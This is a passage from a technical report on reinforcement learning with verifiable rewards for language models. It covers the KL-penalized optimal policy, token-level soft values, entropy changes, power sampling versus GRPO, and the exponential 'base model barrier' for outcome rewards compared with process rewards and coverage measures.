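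Bayes' rule also multiplies odds by a fixed factor to account for new evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula this way, with the base model as the prior, exp(R/λ) as the evidence, and π\* as the posterior. At λ = 0.1, the requirement that a response be correct counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1. Evidence this strong can make an unlikely response probable, but not one whose prior probability is zero.

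### The support restriction is an assumption

Because the formula multiplies q by a finite number, π\* gives probability zero to every response that has probability zero under the base model. The KL penalty already imposes this restriction. If π gives positive probability to a response with q(y | x) = 0, the divergence contains the log of a number divided by zero, and the penalty is infinite. No reward can offset an infinite penalty, so the problem rules out such policies before it is solved, and the formula doesn't prove that reinforcement learning itself preserves support.

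Wu and colleagues explicitly restrict the maximization in their derivation to policies whose support lies inside the base model's, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this condition enforces support preservation. For a softmax model, the condition excludes nothing. Theoretical papers often assume that the starting policy gives every action a positive probability, as *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

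The restriction also disappears if training has no penalty. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note that some recent RLVR methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes. With λ = 0, every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum, even one that puts all its probability on a single response the base model would almost never write. Korbak and colleagues call the resulting tendency to produce only a few top-scoring texts *distribution collapse*.

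As the penalty weight λ shrinks towards zero, π\* instead approaches the distribution you would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong response. Wu and colleagues call this the "KL-free limit" in their February appendix, but it describes training with a vanishing penalty better than training with none. Without a penalty, the objective scores all correct responses equally, and which of them the model ends up with depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

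### How far the correct mass can rise

The table shows c\*, the correct mass of the best policy, for several penalties.

| Base model's correct mass c | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.27% | 96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰² | over 99.99% |

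At λ = 0.1, the success rate on a question that the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts can rise to about 2.2%, which a few dozen samples would probably reveal. With c = 10⁻¹², the same penalty allows a success rate of only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far too low for an experiment to detect. At λ = 0.001, the multiplier is about 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty sets no practical limit for any question in the table.

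Halving λ squares the multiplier. For small c, the correct mass reaches one half when λ is about 1/ln(1/c), which is 0.072 for c = 10⁻⁶ and 0.036 for c = 10⁻¹². Reducing c a millionfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², therefore only halves the λ required.

The formula also applies to the detection limit for 8,192 samples, 3.66 × 10⁻⁴. With λ = 0.1, the best policy exceeds this limit on every question where the base model's correct mass is above about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is some 22,000 times lower than the limit. The penalty thus makes the claim about threshold support precise, but it leaves a wide gap between these two values. A question where the base model's correct mass falls in that gap would look unsolvable before training and solvable afterwards, even if training stayed within what the penalty allows.

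ProRL, one of the recipes that Wu and colleagues evaluated, moves the boundary further by periodically resetting the reference model from which it measures the divergence. If each round of training reached its optimum before the next reset, the odds of a correct response would grow by a factor of e^(1/λ) per round. At λ = 0.1, a total probability of 10⁻¹² on correct responses would rise to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ after one round, 0.05% after two and 91% after three. Real rounds may not reach their optimum, and correct responses with a total probability of 10⁻¹² are unlikely to appear in the first round's samples. But with resets, the penalty no longer keeps the final model close to the original one.

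The choice of reward matters too. Matrenok and colleagues replace the average reward with pass@k while keeping the penalty. They prove that the best policy has the same form as before, except that each question gets its own effective coefficient:

λ_eff = λ / ( k × (1 − c\*)^(k−1) )

c\* is the probability that the new best policy assigns to correct responses, so it appears on both sides and must be found numerically. If c\* is close to zero, the effective coefficient is about λ/k. Training for pass@4 at λ = 0.1 raises the one-in-a-million question to about 31% instead of 2.2%. A question that the base model already answers half the time rises only to about 72%, instead of nearly 100%, because four samples at 72% already succeed more than 99% of the time. How far a rare answer can rise therefore depends on the objective as well as λ.

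All these figures concern the correct mass. The probability of each correct response to a question is multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/λ)/Z, which never exceeds e^(1/λ). In the one-in-a-million example the factor is about 21,600. A correct solution with probability 10⁻¹¹⁰ would rise only to about 10⁻¹⁰⁶, even though the question as a whole had become solvable.

### The same optimum, one token at a time

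The formula for π\* treats a response as one action, but a language model has to write it token by token. The token-level version needs a number for each prefix s that summarizes how well the response can still turn out. This number is the *soft value*:

V(s) = λ log E_q[ exp(R/λ) | s ]

The average is over the base model's continuations from s. If c(s) is the probability that the base model finishes correctly from s, then V(s) = λ log(1 − c(s) + e^(1/λ)c(s)). For a finished response, V is the reward. For the prompt alone, V is λ log Z, the highest objective value any policy can reach.

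The probability of token v after prefix s under π\* is the total probability of responses that begin with s and v, divided by the total for responses that begin with s. Each total equals the base model's probability of the prefix, times the average of exp(R/λ) over continuations, divided by Z. Z cancels in the division, leaving

π\*(v | s) / q(v | s) = exp( (V(s, v) − V(s)) / λ )

A token becomes more probable if writing it raises the soft value, and less probable if it lowers it.

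The soft value can also be computed backwards from the end of the response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) starts with the rewards of finished responses and computes each earlier value from the values one token later, as V(s) = λ log Σ_v q(v | s) exp(V(s, v)/λ).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the token-level form to resolve a mismatch between standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which optimizes token by token, and direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that had been derived for whole responses. In their version, λ times the log of the token ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in soft value. With an outcome reward, the reward term is zero until the last token. Counting the reward as the value of the finished response, as this report does, gives the same ratios.

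Multiplying the ratios along a response of T tokens adds up the changes in V. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

Π_t π\*(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) / q(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) = exp( (R − V(x)) / λ ) = exp(R/λ) / Z

This equals the ratio for the whole response, so the per-response and per-token analyses describe the same policy and the same limit. The limit does not loosen as responses get longer, unlike the bound in Theorem C.3, which grows with every token.

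For the one-in-a-million question at λ = 0.1, a correct response becomes about 21,600 times as likely. That is an average factor of about 1.105 per token over 100 tokens, or about 1.01 over 1,000 tokens. If the changes were spread evenly, someone comparing next-token probabilities would see hardly any difference.

The changes needn't be even. In the earlier example with five decisive steps, the best policy at λ = 0.1 raises the correct mass from 10⁻⁵ to 18%. The token formula gives the probability of the right option at each step, provided the earlier steps were right:

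| Decisive step | Base model | Best policy at λ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26.2% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 10% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 96.1% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 99.6% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 99.96% | 10.0 |

Nearly all the remaining failures happen at the first two steps. Before the first step, the base model's chance of finishing correctly is so small that the possible reward barely offsets the KL penalty for changing the distribution. After three correct steps, that chance is 1%, and the reward easily outweighs the penalty for making the last two steps nearly certain.

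Every correct option was already common under the base model, and no token became more than ten times as probable, so the best policy stays inside the base model's token-level threshold support for any reasonable δ. Its whole responses, however, are correct about one time in five or six on a question that the base model would probably not solve in 8,192 attempts.

The penalty does not limit each token separately. If the base model's only obstacle is a single token with probability 10⁻⁶, after which success is certain, that token's probability rises by the whole factor of 21,600, to 2.2%. We can't tell from a KL penalty alone whether training has recombined familiar steps or made a step the model almost never took more likely, because both cases have the same c and λ, and so the same c\*.

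### Why the optimum cannot explain lost questions

Because e^(1/λ) is greater than 1, the best policy never lowers the correct mass, or pass@k for any question or any k. It therefore can't explain the questions that trained models lose, and neither can the idealized update in the October paper by Wu and colleagues. Those losses must arise because real training departs from the ideal in some way.

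The formula optimizes each question separately, whereas a real model has one set of weights for all of them. Korbak and colleagues point out that the posterior may lie outside the distributions that a language model's parameters can represent. Benchmark questions usually don't appear in the training objective, so we can't infer what happens on them from the best policy on the training questions.

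The objective also gives hard questions little weight. The base model has no penalty and scores c, so reaching the optimum raises a question's score by λ log Z − c. At λ = 0.1, the gain is about 0.43 for a question with c = 0.5 but only 0.0022 for one with c = 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times less. If training stops early, or if two questions favor conflicting parameter updates, the easier one will usually have more influence.

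Losing a rare success also lowers the objective very little. Suppose a question has c = 0.001, so the base model would almost certainly solve it within 8,192 attempts, and training removes every correct response while leaving the relative probabilities of the wrong ones unchanged. The expected reward falls by 0.001. The divergence is −log(1 − 0.001), also about 0.001, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0001 and the objective falls by about 0.0011 in total. The model can no longer solve the question, but a small gain on any other question would outweigh the loss.

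The penalty is this weak because it averages over the trained model's own responses. A response that the trained model no longer produces drops out of the average, so the penalty discourages adding new responses much more than losing old ones. The KL term discourages drift in general, but it is a poor safeguard for rare correct answers.

### Entropy can go up

The odds formula also shows where the withdrawn theorem about entropy went wrong. In the October counterexample from Wu and colleagues, the probability of the correct response rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so its odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1. This is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective when e^(1/λ) = 9, or λ ≈ 0.455. Entropy can therefore rise at the optimum, in this case from 0.325 to 0.693.

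The February proof used the equation H[π] = H[q] − KL(π ‖ q), where H is the entropy. Because a divergence is never negative, the entropy could then never rise. The correct equation is

H[π] = −Σ_y π(y | x) log q(y | x) − KL(π ‖ q)

The first term is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's responses. The proof used the base model's entropy instead. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.204 and the divergence is 0.511, so the trained model's entropy is 1.204 − 0.511 = 0.693. The faulty equation would give 0.325 − 0.511 = −0.186, which is impossible because the entropy of discrete outcomes is never negative.

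With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, the correct response in the same example reaches 99.96% and the entropy falls to about 0.004. In general, the entropy of the best policy depends on how the probability divides between correct and wrong responses and on how varied each group is. Training doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group. If the correct responses are much more varied than the wrong ones, moving probability towards them can raise the entropy even when c\* is close to 1.

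Whether entropy rises or falls can also depend on whether it is measured over next tokens or final answers. In the October experiments of Wu and colleagues, the entropy of final answers fell in every comparison between a base model and its trained version. For DAPO-32B it fell from 1.61 to 0.61, even though the average entropy of the next-token distributions rose. The trained model spread probability more evenly across next tokens on average, but its responses gave the same answer more often.

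### Sharpening whole responses without a reward

Researchers often describe reinforcement learning as *sharpening*, meaning that it makes the base model's likely responses even likelier. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how much of its benefit sharpening can provide without training. They sampled from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α above 1 and rescales:

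p_α(y | x) ∝ q(y | x)^α

The power distribution is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective. If the reward is log q(y | x), the base model's log-probability, and 1/λ = α − 1, the formula for π\* becomes q^α. The method uses no verifier, so it relies entirely on likely responses tending to be correct.

Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α raises each token's probability to the power α, but the result differs from the power distribution because temperature sampling rescales after every token, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves. It therefore divides q(y | x)^α by a product of normalizers that differ from one prefix to another, whereas the power distribution uses the same constant for every response.

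Karan and Du illustrate this with responses of two tokens, each a or b. The four probabilities they give add up to 0.9, so the table rescales them to sum to 1. The response aa never occurs, and α is 2.

| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44.4% | 39.0% | 56.1% |
| ba | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| bb | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |

The most likely response is ab, but the most likely first token is b, because b leads to two responses with a combined probability of 55.6%. Lowering the temperature sharpens the first-token distribution regardless of which token follows, so b becomes more likely and ab less likely. The power distribution sharpens the distribution over complete responses, so it favours ab.

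*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that, in general, the power distribution at each token equals the low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor that reflects how likely the possible continuations are. This factor plays the same role as the soft value, and it disappears at the last token because no continuation remains.

Computing the power distribution exactly would require summing over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from a draft, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new draft by comparing its probability under q^α with the old draft's, with a correction for how likely the rewrite was. Their sampler builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens and uses α = 4. The comparison below includes models trained on competition mathematics with GRPO, a widely used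 RLVR algorithm. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, which were not part of the training.

| Test and model | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
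| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On mathematics, power sampling brought the two Qwen models within four points of GRPO. Sampling at a low temperature was enough to get about two thirds of GRPO's gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about half with Qwen2.5-7B. Power sampling had its largest advantages over GRPO with Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO training seems to have gone badly there, since it added less than a point on mathematics and lowered the programming score. The Qwen results are therefore more informative, though both models come from the same family.

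Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it solved more problems than the GRPO model for every k above 1, and at large k it matched the base model. But it generated nearly nine times as many tokens per response as ordinary sampling.

It is doubtful that the sampler follows the power distribution closely. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers fail to reproduce the distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, trace the inefficiency to choosing the positions where rewrites start at random. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain decision points, so most rewrites start in the wrong place. The accuracy figures are valid either way, but they come from a procedure that searches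 for likely responses and may not sample from q^α itself.

For the models in this experiment, much of the gain in single-attempt accuracy was available from the base model's own probabilities, without new information about which answers were right. This supports a modest version of the claim about support, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning only sharpens likelihoods. GRPO responses did cluster where the base model's likelihood was highest, but two methods can reach similar average accuracy while solving different questions.

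The two kinds of sharpening can have opposite effects when the correct response is unlikely. Suppose that each of the five decisive steps has a single alternative with probability 0.9, and that the same choices follow whichever option the model takes. The factor for future continuations is then the same for both options, and *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) notes that the power distribution and low temperature agree under that condition. At α = 4, the probability of the right option at each step falls from 10% to about 0.015%, and the probability of a correct response falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. The best policy for a correctness reward, with λ = 0.1, raises the probability of a correct response from 10⁻⁵ to 18%. We can't tell from average scores on MATH500 whether GRPO's remaining lead over power sampling comes from questions like this one.

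## The base model barrier: rewards for final answers and for each token

The KL formula gives the policy that training should reach, but not how many attempts that takes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, count the attempts for a simplified language model and prove results for both whole responses and single tokens. If the reward checks only the finished response, the number of attempts needed to solve prompts on which the base model has almost no chance can grow exponentially with the response's length. If the reward checks every token, the number grows roughly in proportion to the length.

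This "base model barrier" concerns how efficiently a model can learn. Every response has positive probability in the paper's setup, so again no response is outside the base model's exact support. The paper instead calls a prompt off support when the base model is hardly more likely to write the correct response than uniform random guessing.

### One correct response per prompt

The model writes exactly N tokens and chooses each from V options (the paper writes k for V). A softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in a real language model, and the score of token v at position i is

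z_v = w · φ(x, y₁…y_{i−1}, v)

Here φ is a fixed vector of numbers, the *features*, that describes the prompt, the tokens so far and the candidate token. Its norm is at most 1. Training changes only the weight vector w, which is like training the last layer of a neural network and freezing the rest. The same w is used for every prompt and position, so, unlike in the tables for which Theorem C.1 holds, learning on one prompt can affect another.

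The first assumption is that each prompt has exactly one correct response y\*. The correct mass c is therefore the probability of y\* under the base model, which the paper calls the *likelihood*.

The second is a *margin* condition. Some weight vector w\* of length 1 must score the correct next token at least γ higher than every other token whenever all earlier tokens are correct. Multiplying w\* by a number R widens every gap to at least Rγ, so each wrong token gets at most e^(−Rγ) times the probability of the correct one. With V = 10, N = 20, γ = 0.1 and R = 100, the model writes the whole response correctly more than 99% of the time. The condition guarantees that a good model exists, and the theorems are about how many *reward queries* (checks of a response) an algorithm needs to find one.

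### Prompts that the base model sometimes solves

The algorithm is a basic form of policy gradient. It samples a response and, if the response is correct, moves w a small step in the direction that makes that response more likely. If the response is wrong, w stays the same. Because only y\* can earn a reward, every update is one that supervised training on y\* would also make. Reinforcement learning makes these updates less often, about once every 1/α attempts on a prompt where y\* has likelihood α.

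The proof builds on this equivalence. The supervised loss, −log π(y\* | x), is a convex function of w, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Updates with a large loss bring w closer to the scaled-up w\*, so the initial squared distance between them limits the total loss over the run. This squared distance is about 1/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors. A fixed step size adds a factor of N to the limit, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu remove it by taking smaller steps when the gradient is large. With rewards instead of labels, the same limit applies to the sum of the losses after each is multiplied by the chance of sampling y\*. On prompts where this chance is at least α, the total unweighted loss can therefore be up to 1/α times the limit.

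A better search rule reduces the cost further. For each new prompt, the current model answers once. Only if it fails does the algorithm draw up to about 1/α further responses, each with even odds from the base model or from a uniform guesser. To bring the average error down to ε (in this section an error rate, not a support threshold), training needs about 1/(γ²ε) prompts. The model fails on only about 1/γ² of them, so the number of reward queries is about

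(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

up to logarithmic factors.

In this analysis the base model only supplies candidate responses, and the weights start from zero. Ordinary RLVR starts from the base model's weights and samples from the current model, with no uniform guesses mixed in. The paper's appendix gives a weaker guarantee for that case. If the base model's average likelihood is 40%, a random prompt has a nearly 40% chance of ending up with a likelihood close to 1, after a number of steps that grows only linearly with N. Because the guarantee covers only that share of prompts, training could satisfy it by making the model more consistent without raising its average accuracy.

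### The Likelihood Quantile

A base model has a different likelihood on every prompt. The *Likelihood Quantile* summarizes them:

Q(ε) = the largest α such that at most a share ε of prompts have q(y\* | x) ≤ α

(Strictly, Q(ε) is the supremum of such α.) If training may end with an error of ε, the model can fail on roughly a fraction ε of prompts, and Q(ε) is the likelihood on the hardest prompts it still has to solve.

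Suppose the likelihood is 0.01 on 90% of prompts and 10⁻²⁰ on the other 10%. For a target error of 20%, the model can fail on all the hard prompts, so Q(0.2) = 0.01. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives (100 + 5)/0.01, or about 10,500 queries. For a target error of 5%, the model must solve at least half of the hard prompts, so Q(0.05) = 10⁻²⁰ and the formula gives about 10²² queries.

A uniform guesser has Q(ε) = V^(−N) for every ε below 1. The search checks at most on the order of V^N/γ² responses, because it includes uniform guesses, which eventually produce every response. With V = 10 and N = 20, V^N is 10²⁰. Checking that many responses at a million per second would take about three million years.

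The paper counts a prompt as on support if the likelihood is at most polynomially small in N, such as 1/N², and as off support if it is close to V^(−N), which leaves a wide gap between the two. A likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰ is ten billion times higher than that of a uniform guess in this example, but still far too low for most training runs. As with threshold support, the practical boundary depends on the number of attempts.

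### Checking one token at a time

A process reward avoids the exponential dependence on response length. In the paper, this reward is 1 for a prefix if every token so far matches y\*, and 0 otherwise. The relevant property of the base model is then the *token-level Likelihood Quantile*, which has the same definition but replaces the likelihood with the probability of the least likely correct token, given the correct tokens before it. For a uniform guesser, this quantile is 1/V for a response of any length. It is never lower than the whole-response quantile, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor.

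The algorithm works as follows:

1. The current model writes a complete response. If it is correct, the algorithm uses it for the update.
2. Otherwise the algorithm starts again at the first position. It draws a token, with even odds from the base model or uniformly at random, and checks it with the process reward.
3. If the token is wrong, it draws again at the same position, up to m times. It then moves on to the next position.
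4. After the last position, the update raises the probability of every token before the first mistake.

Suppose the correct response begins 4, 7, 2. The algorithm might draw 9, 1 and 4 at the first position and keep the 4 after three queries, so it doesn't have to find the 4 again while it searches for the 7. An outcome reward is 0 whether only the last token is wrong or all of them are, so each new attempt has to find every token again.

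A uniform guesser with ten options needs ten draws on average to find each token, or 200 for a response of 20 tokens. To make success likely in a single pass, the theorem sets the limit m well above the average, at 2(ln N + 1) × min(1/Q_token, V), where Q_token is the token-level quantile. In the example this allows up to 80 draws per position, eight times the average needed. The total number of reward queries over the training run is about

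N × min(1/Q_token, V) / γ² + 1 / (γ²ε)

again up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case the first term is NV/γ², compared with V^N/γ² for outcome rewards.

The table shows the average number of queries needed to find one correct 20-token response when all draws come from the base model and redraws are unlimited.

| Base model's probabilities for the correct tokens | Whole response | Queries with an outcome reward | Queries with a process reward |
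|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty at 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 200 |
| All twenty at 0.5 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 1 million | 40 |
| Five at 0.1, the rest certain | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 65 |
| One at 10⁻⁶, the rest certain | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | about 1 million |

Process rewards help a lot when a response is improbable only because it requires many fairly likely choices in a row. They don't help when a single required token is very unlikely, as in the last row. The algorithm then depends on its uniform draws, which find any given token in at most about 2V attempts on average. That is 20 attempts when the vocabulary size V is 10, and 100,000 when it is 50,000.

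The process reward also supplies so much information that a program could use it to recover y\* in about 200 queries, without any base model, by trying tokens. The algorithm does essentially this and then trains on the result as if it were a labelled example. The theorem therefore shows that reinforcement learning can leave the base model's whole-response support, but with a checker that reveals the answer token by token.

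The base model still saves work if it is good at single tokens. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give an example in which every position is equally hard. Supervised training with a fixed step size needs a number of labelled samples proportional to N to write whole responses reliably. With about N times fewer samples, the model's token-level quantile is bounded below by a constant, and training with process rewards can then make whole responses reliable with a number of queries proportional to N instead of NV. They note, however, that supervised training with an adaptive step size would need no more labelled samples than this combination.

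### The lower bounds and their worst cases

The exponential number of reward checks described so far is only an upper limit for particular algorithms. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no algorithm restricted to outcome rewards can avoid it in general, even one that chooses freely which responses to check.

The proof starts from a guessing game. Someone picks one of M options at random, and a player makes guesses and is told only whether each one is right. After l guesses, the player has missed with probability at least (M − l)/M, so a good chance of success takes a number of guesses proportional to M. The proof then constructs a set of prompts, numbering on the order of 1/γ² up to a factor of N, whose correct responses are independent random strings. Each prompt has its own features for the tokens that matter, so learning one answer gives no information about the others, and the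 player has to win a separate game for every prompt. On prompts where the base model is no better than uniform, each game has V^N options.

The lower bound therefore relies on a case much like the table of responses that made Theorem C.1 true. The model formally has one shared weight vector, but each prompt uses almost entirely separate parts of it. The theorem shows that exponentially hard cases exist, but not that a given prompt with a tiny likelihood is one of them.

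Some cases that satisfy the same assumptions are easy. Suppose the correct response to a hard prompt has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ under the base model and contains 20 uncertain tokens, each of which also appears, with the same features, as the only uncertain token in the correct response to some easier prompt. Outcome rewards on the easier prompts can then make the correct response to the hard prompt common before any sample has solved it, as in the earlier example with five decisive steps. The Likelihood Quantile can't distinguish this case from a hopeless one because it depends only on the base model's probabilities, not on what prompts share.

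A further lower bound shows that, in the worst case, pretraining on a modest amount of labelled data does not lift every likelihood out of the exponentially small range, as it would need to for reinforcement learning to take over. Any method that trains a linear model of this kind on n labelled samples can end up with Q(ε) ≤ V^(−N) unless n is at least on the order of 1/(γ²ε). With about that many samples, supervised training alone reaches an error near ε, so outcome rewards can add little.

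This bound comes from an example in which the correct response to each prompt is either all 1s or all 2s, decided by a coin flip. The features depend only on the prompt and the current token, and every token besides 1 and 2 has features halfway between theirs. For any weights, the product of the probabilities of 1 and 2 at a position is therefore at most 1/V². The product of the probabilities of the two candidate responses is then at most V^(−2N), so at least one of them has probability V^(−N) or lower. On a prompt missing from the training data, the model has no information about which response is correct, so half the time the correct one is the less likely of the two.

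A person who knew the two candidates would do far better by choosing the first token at random and repeating it, which is right half the time. The linear model can't do this because its features don't include the previous token. A transformer could easily learn from other prompts to repeat a token. The pretraining bound therefore depends partly on the features being bad and fixed, whereas pretraining a real language model consists largely of learning better features.

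### The synthetic task and MATH500

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the theory on a synthetic task with responses of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. The prompts formed 32 clusters of nearly identical vectors. The correct token at each position depended on the prompt and on the token before it. They trained the base model with 1,000 steps of supervised learning, then ran policy gradient for 4,000 steps with 1,024 prompts per step, sampling from the current model.

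At the start, 4 of the 32 cluster centres had a likelihood below 10⁻¹². With outcome rewards, these likelihoods stayed near zero and the test error levelled off, whereas with process rewards their average rose and the test error kept falling. This run didn't redraw tokens one at a time, so the process reward probably helped by extending the correct prefix gradually. According to a related result in the paper, training improves the first i tokens once the sampler gets those i tokens right reasonably often.

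The failure with outcome rewards is expected given the sampling budget. Each cluster received about 128,000 attempts, so at a likelihood of 10⁻¹² the chance of even one success was about one in eight million. Uniform guessing would give a far lower likelihood, 32^(−128) or about 10⁻¹⁹³, and these centres were not necessarily close to that. A response's likelihood can be far above the paper's theoretical definition of off support and still be too low for sampling to find it.

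Unlike the worst-case construction, the experiment used the same features for all prompts to link each token to the one before it, so training on the other clusters could have helped the four hard ones. Any such help was too small to raise them above zero. This suggests that some sharing between prompts is not enough to overcome the barrier, although the experiment covered only one task, and the features that described the prompts hardly overlapped between clusters.

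The paper's evidence from real language models is much weaker. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, on the 500 problems of MATH500. For each problem, they sampled 64 responses and used the share of correct ones as the likelihood. Qwen3-8B had the higher quantile for large ε, but below some value of ε both quantiles were zero. The researchers interpret this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support.

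No successes in 64 samples means only that the correct mass is probably below about 4.6%, a bound far above V^(−N). The researchers also sampled with top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 50, so some of the zeros may come from truncation. The quantile curves also don't show which problems each model failed. If each model had no successes on 3% of the problems, both curves would be zero at the bottom, even if Qwen3-8B solved every problem the base model failed and failed others that the base model solved. The comparison also includes every change between the two released models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

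### Many correct responses and imperfect checkers

The MATH500 measurement also differs from the theory because it counts any response with the right final answer as correct, while the theory allows only one correct string. The estimate for Qwen2.5-32B showed that the probability of one string is a poor measure of difficulty for real models. The number of attempts before the first reward depends on the correct mass, so the barrier applies to them only on questions where the correct mass is tiny.

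The proofs don't carry over directly either. They depend on every reward pointing to the same response, which makes each update a supervised step towards a fixed target. With many correct responses, the target changes from sample to sample.

Process rewards are also harder to define when there are many correct responses. If there is only one, the reward can check whether a prefix matches it. Checking whether a prefix begins any of many correct responses excludes almost nothing, because the model can nearly always write that it made a mistake and start over. A useful process reward would have to estimate how likely the model is to succeed from each prefix, much like the soft value in the KL analysis. The paper assumes that the reward is exact and leaves open how to learn one.

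Even small errors in the process reward can make the number of queries exponential in N again. Take a uniform guesser with V = 10 and N = 20, and suppose the process reward accepts each wrong token with probability 0.05. An accepted token is then correct with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%, and all 20 tokens are correct in only about one pass in 1,700. If a reliable check of the final answer can identify that pass, the search still takes fewer than a million queries on average, compared with 10²⁰ without a process reward. The number of queries grows by a factor of about 1.45 per token instead of 10.

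### Coverage in other theories

Other theoretical work states the requirement in terms of *coverage*, meaning how much probability the base model gives to the responses that a good policy would write. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage by the largest ratio π\*(y | x)/q(y | x) over all prompts and responses, where π\* is the best policy under a KL penalty. For rewards of 0 and 1, this ratio is the factor e^(1/λ)/Z from the KL analysis, taken at the hardest prompt.

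They separate the number of reward checks from the number of samples drawn from the model. In their setting, differences in reward are linear in the features of whole responses, so checking one response gives information about others. Their algorithm draws many responses but checks only those whose features differ enough from what it has already seen. This makes the number of checks independent of coverage, but the number of samples still depends on it, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can avoid this dependence in hard cases. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, even the number of checks becomes exponentially large, because a wrong response earns 0 however close it is to being correct.

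Foster and colleagues also define a token-level coefficient, the largest ratio for any single token given its prefix. For a response of N tokens, this coefficient can be at most 2 while the whole-response coefficient is at least 2^N, or about a million when N is 20. They prove that an algorithm can have complexity polynomial in the token-level coefficient and the other parameters, even though it receives rewards only for complete responses.

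This theorem is consistent with the exponential barrier for outcome rewards because it requires two conditions. The algorithm must be able to restart from any prefix, and π\* must itself be a linear model that writes one token at a time. The second condition is the demanding one, because the token probabilities of π\* depend on the soft value, which reflects the chance of finishing correctly from each prefix. If π\* is linear in the features, the features must already contain the information needed to predict those chances, up to some unknown weights. An algorithm that learns the weights has in effect built its own process reward. In the worst case constructed by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, a token's features don't show whether the earlier tokens were right, so a linear model can't represent π\* and the theorem doesn't apply.

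The largest ratio has the drawback that one hopeless prompt makes it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead measure how often the ratio is large. For a sampling budget of M responses per prompt, their *coverage profile* is

Cov_M = the probability that p(y | x)/q(y | x) ≥ M

where p is the policy to be matched and y is a response drawn from it. If p always writes the one correct response, Cov_M is the share of prompts with a likelihood of at most 1/M. This is the Likelihood Quantile read in the other direction: it takes a budget and returns the share of prompts out of reach. In the example with likelihoods of 0.01 and 10⁻²⁰, a budget of 1,000 gives a coverage profile of 10%.

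Chen and colleagues also studied how next-token training affects coverage of whole responses. A standard argument bounds Cov_M by the KL divergence between the two policies divided by log(M/e). The divergence adds up over tokens, so the bound quickly becomes useless as responses get longer. At 0.05 per token, the divergence reaches 10 after 200 tokens, and the bound then guarantees a Cov_M of 10% only with a budget of about e¹⁰¹, or 10⁴⁴, samples.

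They prove that training on next tokens can do much better than this bound suggests. For linear models, coverage depends on how much the tokens vary given their prefixes, not directly on length, so adding long stretches of predictable text has little effect on it. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length while coverage stayed about the same. In another run, the divergence kept improving even as coverage got worse. A better average next-token loss therefore doesn't guarantee that sampling can reach more correct responses.

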